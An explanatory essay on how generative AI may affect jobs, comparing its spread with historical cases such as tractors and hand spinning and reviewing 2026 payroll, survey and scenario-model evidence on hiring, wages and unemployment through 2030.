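OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving anyone with a web browser access to generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request. Less than three and a half years later, 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees were using such software, according to a Banque de France survey that Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed. Nearly forty years after tractors went on sale, only 23% of American farms had one, and power looms needed about thirty years to take over British cotton weaving.

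But these figures make AI look further ahead than it is. A farmer with a tractor ploughed most of his land with it, while the French total includes firms that called their use limited or experimental. Only 31% of the firms that used AI had seen any gain in productivity, and 38% of firms said the main thing keeping them from using it more was a lack of uses for it.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, that AI had a part in about 1.4% of American work by mid-2026. They used what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do in their jobs to estimate that the tasks AI affects make up about 14% of all work, a figure they consider conservative. They then assumed that people used AI for such tasks about one time in ten. The power loom was at a similarly early stage in 1815, when it wove about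 5% of Britain's cotton cloth.

AI may not stay at this stage for as long as the tractor did. A farmer whose first tractor could only plough had to buy another to weed, but a firm that pays for an AI service usually gets the next model through the same account. Hurst's colleague Sanjog Misra says that people were talking to AI in January 2025 and giving it jobs to do on its own by early 2026.

Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) summarises a speech in which the American central banker Michael Barr set out three possible futures for AI. In the mildest, AI spreads as gradually as the internet and the personal computer did, and students have time to choose different training. People will probably have less time to retire or retrain than farm families had, so speed favours the cautionary reading, but by much less than a comparison of 67% with 23% implies.

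### How many jobs it reaches

Hurst thinks displaced farmers could move into manufacturing because the gap in skills was small and factories were growing at the right time. He contrasts them with the roughly 2 million American men who left the workforce over the past 25 years, as manufacturing shrank and no neighbouring industry could take them on.

AI reaches far more kinds of work than a tractor could. Korinek and colleagues class 62.4% of American workers as cognitive workers, meaning people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI may apply to be an insurance clerk or a paralegal, but AI is changing those jobs at the same time.

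AI has still hardly touched some kinds of work. By the same measure of what people ask Claude to do, AI affects 22% of the work in cognitive occupations and 1% of the work in all others. Canadian workers report a similar divide. In the year to March 2026, 65.6% of those in professional, scientific and technical services used generative AI at work, compared with 17.5% in agriculture and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants (Liang 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*).

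People displaced from offices may therefore have to move towards physical work, the reverse of the path that farm families took over two or three generations. Few do so now. Korinek and colleagues found that among unemployed cognitive workers who got a job in 2010–19, 19% got one outside the cognitive occupations, including 28% of sales and office staff and 10% of managers and professionals. They also cite studies in which displaced workers took pay cuts of 10 to 20% when they found new jobs, with the biggest losses among those who changed occupation. Many American farm hands, by contrast, earned more after they left farming.

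Distance, which kept many Essex spinners out of the mills, should be less of a barrier now. An office worker today probably lives within reach of many employers and may get unemployment insurance while looking for work. This supports the hopeful side on Hurst's third question, but overall the breadth of AI favours the cautionary side. Better robots could make things worse by affecting physical jobs too. Korinek and colleagues left robots out of their analysis, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

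### Whether people want more of what AI makes

Farms shed workers partly because people eat only so much. Demand for software or advice may have no such limit, since someone who could never afford a lawyer might ask legal questions every week if the answers cost a few pence.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil divides writers on AI and work into three camps. The "alarmed", including Korinek and Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of office labour within about a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect slow change over several decades. The "excited", such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. The alarmed and the excited differ partly over how much more people will buy.

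Suppose 100 people draft contracts and AI lets each of them do 57% more, the gain Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 in the middle of their three scenarios. If the price falls in proportion, it drops by 36%. The number who keep their jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. At an elasticity of 1, they buy just enough extra to keep total spending on contracts the same.

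| How buyers respond | Demand elasticity | Extra work that people buy | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As for food in the earlier farm example | 0.16 | 7% | 69 |
| As Korinek and colleagues assume | 0.5 | 25% | 80 |
| Spending stays the same | 1 | 57% | 100 |
| Buyers want much more | 2 | 146% | 157 |

Korinek and colleagues set the figure at 0.5 for every task in the economy, which puts contracts and software closer to food than enthusiasts would. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Their choice makes job losses in the affected occupations a more likely result of their analysis.

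The table also assumes that people keep doing the work with AI's help. If AI drafts contracts alone, extra demand for contracts means more work for AI. People bought far more cotton yarn after 1780, but the mills spun it, and the women who spun by hand gained nothing. According to usage data that Korinek and colleagues cite, people hand over the whole task in about half of their conversations on Claude's website. The share is about three-quarters when firms connect Claude to their own software.

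Demand for cognitive work does not yet support either reading. It could prove far more elastic than demand for food, but it will protect jobs only where people still do part of the work.

### Work that nobody counted

Much of the spinning and sewing in Postrel's hopeful argument was unpaid, whereas most of the hours that AI now saves are paid. If software takes over a secretary's job, she gains 35 free hours a week but loses her salary. This difference favours the cautionary reading, although AI may also shorten unpaid chores at home. Korinek and colleagues leave that benefit out of their model because most of it lies outside GDP.

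Modern paid work is much easier to count than hand spinning was. Payroll companies can report on millions of employees every month, so governments can see job losses while there is still time to respond.

Payroll studies can't measure all of AI's effect on work. The best American one covers only full-time employees, very few of whom work for firms with fewer than ten people. A freelance translator whose agency pays her by the word is in a similar position to Griggs's spinners, who were paid by the pound. If the agency sends her fewer texts, she loses work without being dismissed, and payroll data don't record a lost job. French researchers place translators and interpreters among the occupations most exposed to AI.

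Women also do a disproportionate share of the work exposed to AI, as they did of spinning. They hold about 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to generative AI, compared with 49.5% of all jobs (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*). Accounting, administrative and secretarial jobs are the most exposed. The imbalance is smaller than in spinning, which employed almost no men.

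### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or help with.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. That is 19% fewer than the 110 or so there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others.

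Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The falls came in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them do the tasks.

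The researchers call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged for a time around the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis in the 2025 version of the study was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has since widened from 15% to 19%, long after interest rates peaked, and that neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why the jobs where AI does the task itself have fared worst.

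The French results look milder for total employment but just as severe for hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that firms using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring on permanent contracts fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Among people aged 21 to 29, this amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

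Hiring can fall this far without much effect on headcount because fewer people are leaving too. Young people's departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If an occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, with these changes it would hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by only five people a year, even though it hired 28 fewer. Some people may be staying because there are fewer jobs to move to.

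The Canadian evidence conflicts. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. A newer study from the same agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people were having more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 13.9 in 2025, while people lost or left their jobs at nearly the same rate in both. The researchers caution that AI may not be the only cause.

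American unemployment figures give little support to the idea that AI is already putting many people out of work. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But statisticians usually assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one is in neither group. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for highly exposed workers. Brookings' review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, judges the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

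If AI is behind the fall in hiring, the closest precedent is English bootmaking, which shrank mainly because young men stopped joining it. That precedent is more encouraging for a forty-year-old accountant than the history of spinning. A young man who stayed out of bootmaking in the 1880s could look for work in trades that the boot machines hadn't touched, but a graduate who can't get a first job in accounting may find that law firms and publishers are also hiring fewer beginners. The pattern so far supports the hopeful reading for people with experience and the cautionary one for people without it.

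### Three scenarios for 2030

AI's effects have been small so far. Korinek and colleagues think this could mean that AI is a modest technology, or that something much larger is only beginning. They built a model of the American economy to work out what each possibility would mean by the start of 2030. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks and helps people with others. Displaced workers have to look for jobs, mostly in other kinds of occupation, where they struggle to get hired.

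| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Growth of GDP, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
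| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the rates in the last two rows would be 2.9% and 3.8%. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about their expectations of AI, and the typical answers led to results close to those in the substantial scenario.

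Farming's share of the American workforce fell by about half a percentage point a year between 1945 and 1970. In the substantial scenario, cognitive jobs disappear slightly faster, at about 0.7 points a year. Employers could still shed all those jobs by not replacing people who retire, and most of the harm would fall on young applicants. In the extreme scenario, cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the workforce disappear in three and a half years, and retirements would account for less than half of the losses.

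These scenarios also differ from the farm precedent in their assumption about new tasks. In the research that Korinek and colleagues draw on, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. Most of the American farm workers who left the land after the war did so in the first period. Even in the modest scenario, today's workers gain only one new task for every two they lose.

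The model's results depend heavily on how quickly employers cut pay in cognitive jobs. If pay adjusts at once, it ends up 42% lower in the extreme scenario, and unemployment among cognitive workers stays at 2.6%. If pay hardly adjusts, it ends up 3% higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. The first outcome is roughly what happened to the handloom weavers, and the second is roughly what happened to the hand spinners.

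Families could also fare as differently as they did around 1800. Suppose a secretary and an electrician live together and would each earn $50,000 without AI. In the extreme scenario, the secretary would earn about $44,000, if she kept her job, and the electrician would earn nearly $67,000. Together they would be better off, like the Lancashire weaver whose wife had lost her spinning work. A couple who were both secretaries would lose about $11,500 between them.

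The model gives the hopeful reading some support. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but the average wage is only 10% higher. As in Allen's account of Engels' pause, pay lags because it takes time to build enough machines. The average wage would be 30% higher if owners could add capital without any rise in its cost, and 9% lower if capital were much harder to add than the researchers assume. Much of the capital that AI needs is computers, which firms can install in a year or two, so an Engels' pause might be shorter this time, at least for workers whose jobs AI can't do.

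The model may understate the harm. In it, a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician earns an experienced electrician's pay from the first day. It also leaves out any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, which was the weak point in the argument that cheap food pays for other work. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) presents a different model, which implies that AI would triple productivity but eliminate 23% of employment, half of it within five years. In one of that model's long-run scenarios, AI improves without limit and employment rises.

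The Economist describes a break with the past in which output per person grows by more than 2.5% a year while wages stay weak, profits jump and many industries shed jobs. The modest scenario would not show such a break. The substantial scenario would only partly fit this description. Output per person would grow by about 5% a year, and income from capital would be 19% higher than without AI, but the average wage would rise slightly faster than usual, so someone who waited for weak wages before calling it a break would miss it. In the extreme scenario the average wage would also mislead, because the pay of cognitive workers would fall while everyone else's rose sharply.

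None of the signs could have distinguished the three scenarios in 2026, because Korinek and colleagues start them all from the same point and nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The model also leaves out recessions, when The Economist expects a break to show first. If a recession came while AI was spreading quickly, unemployment could rise well above the figures in the table.
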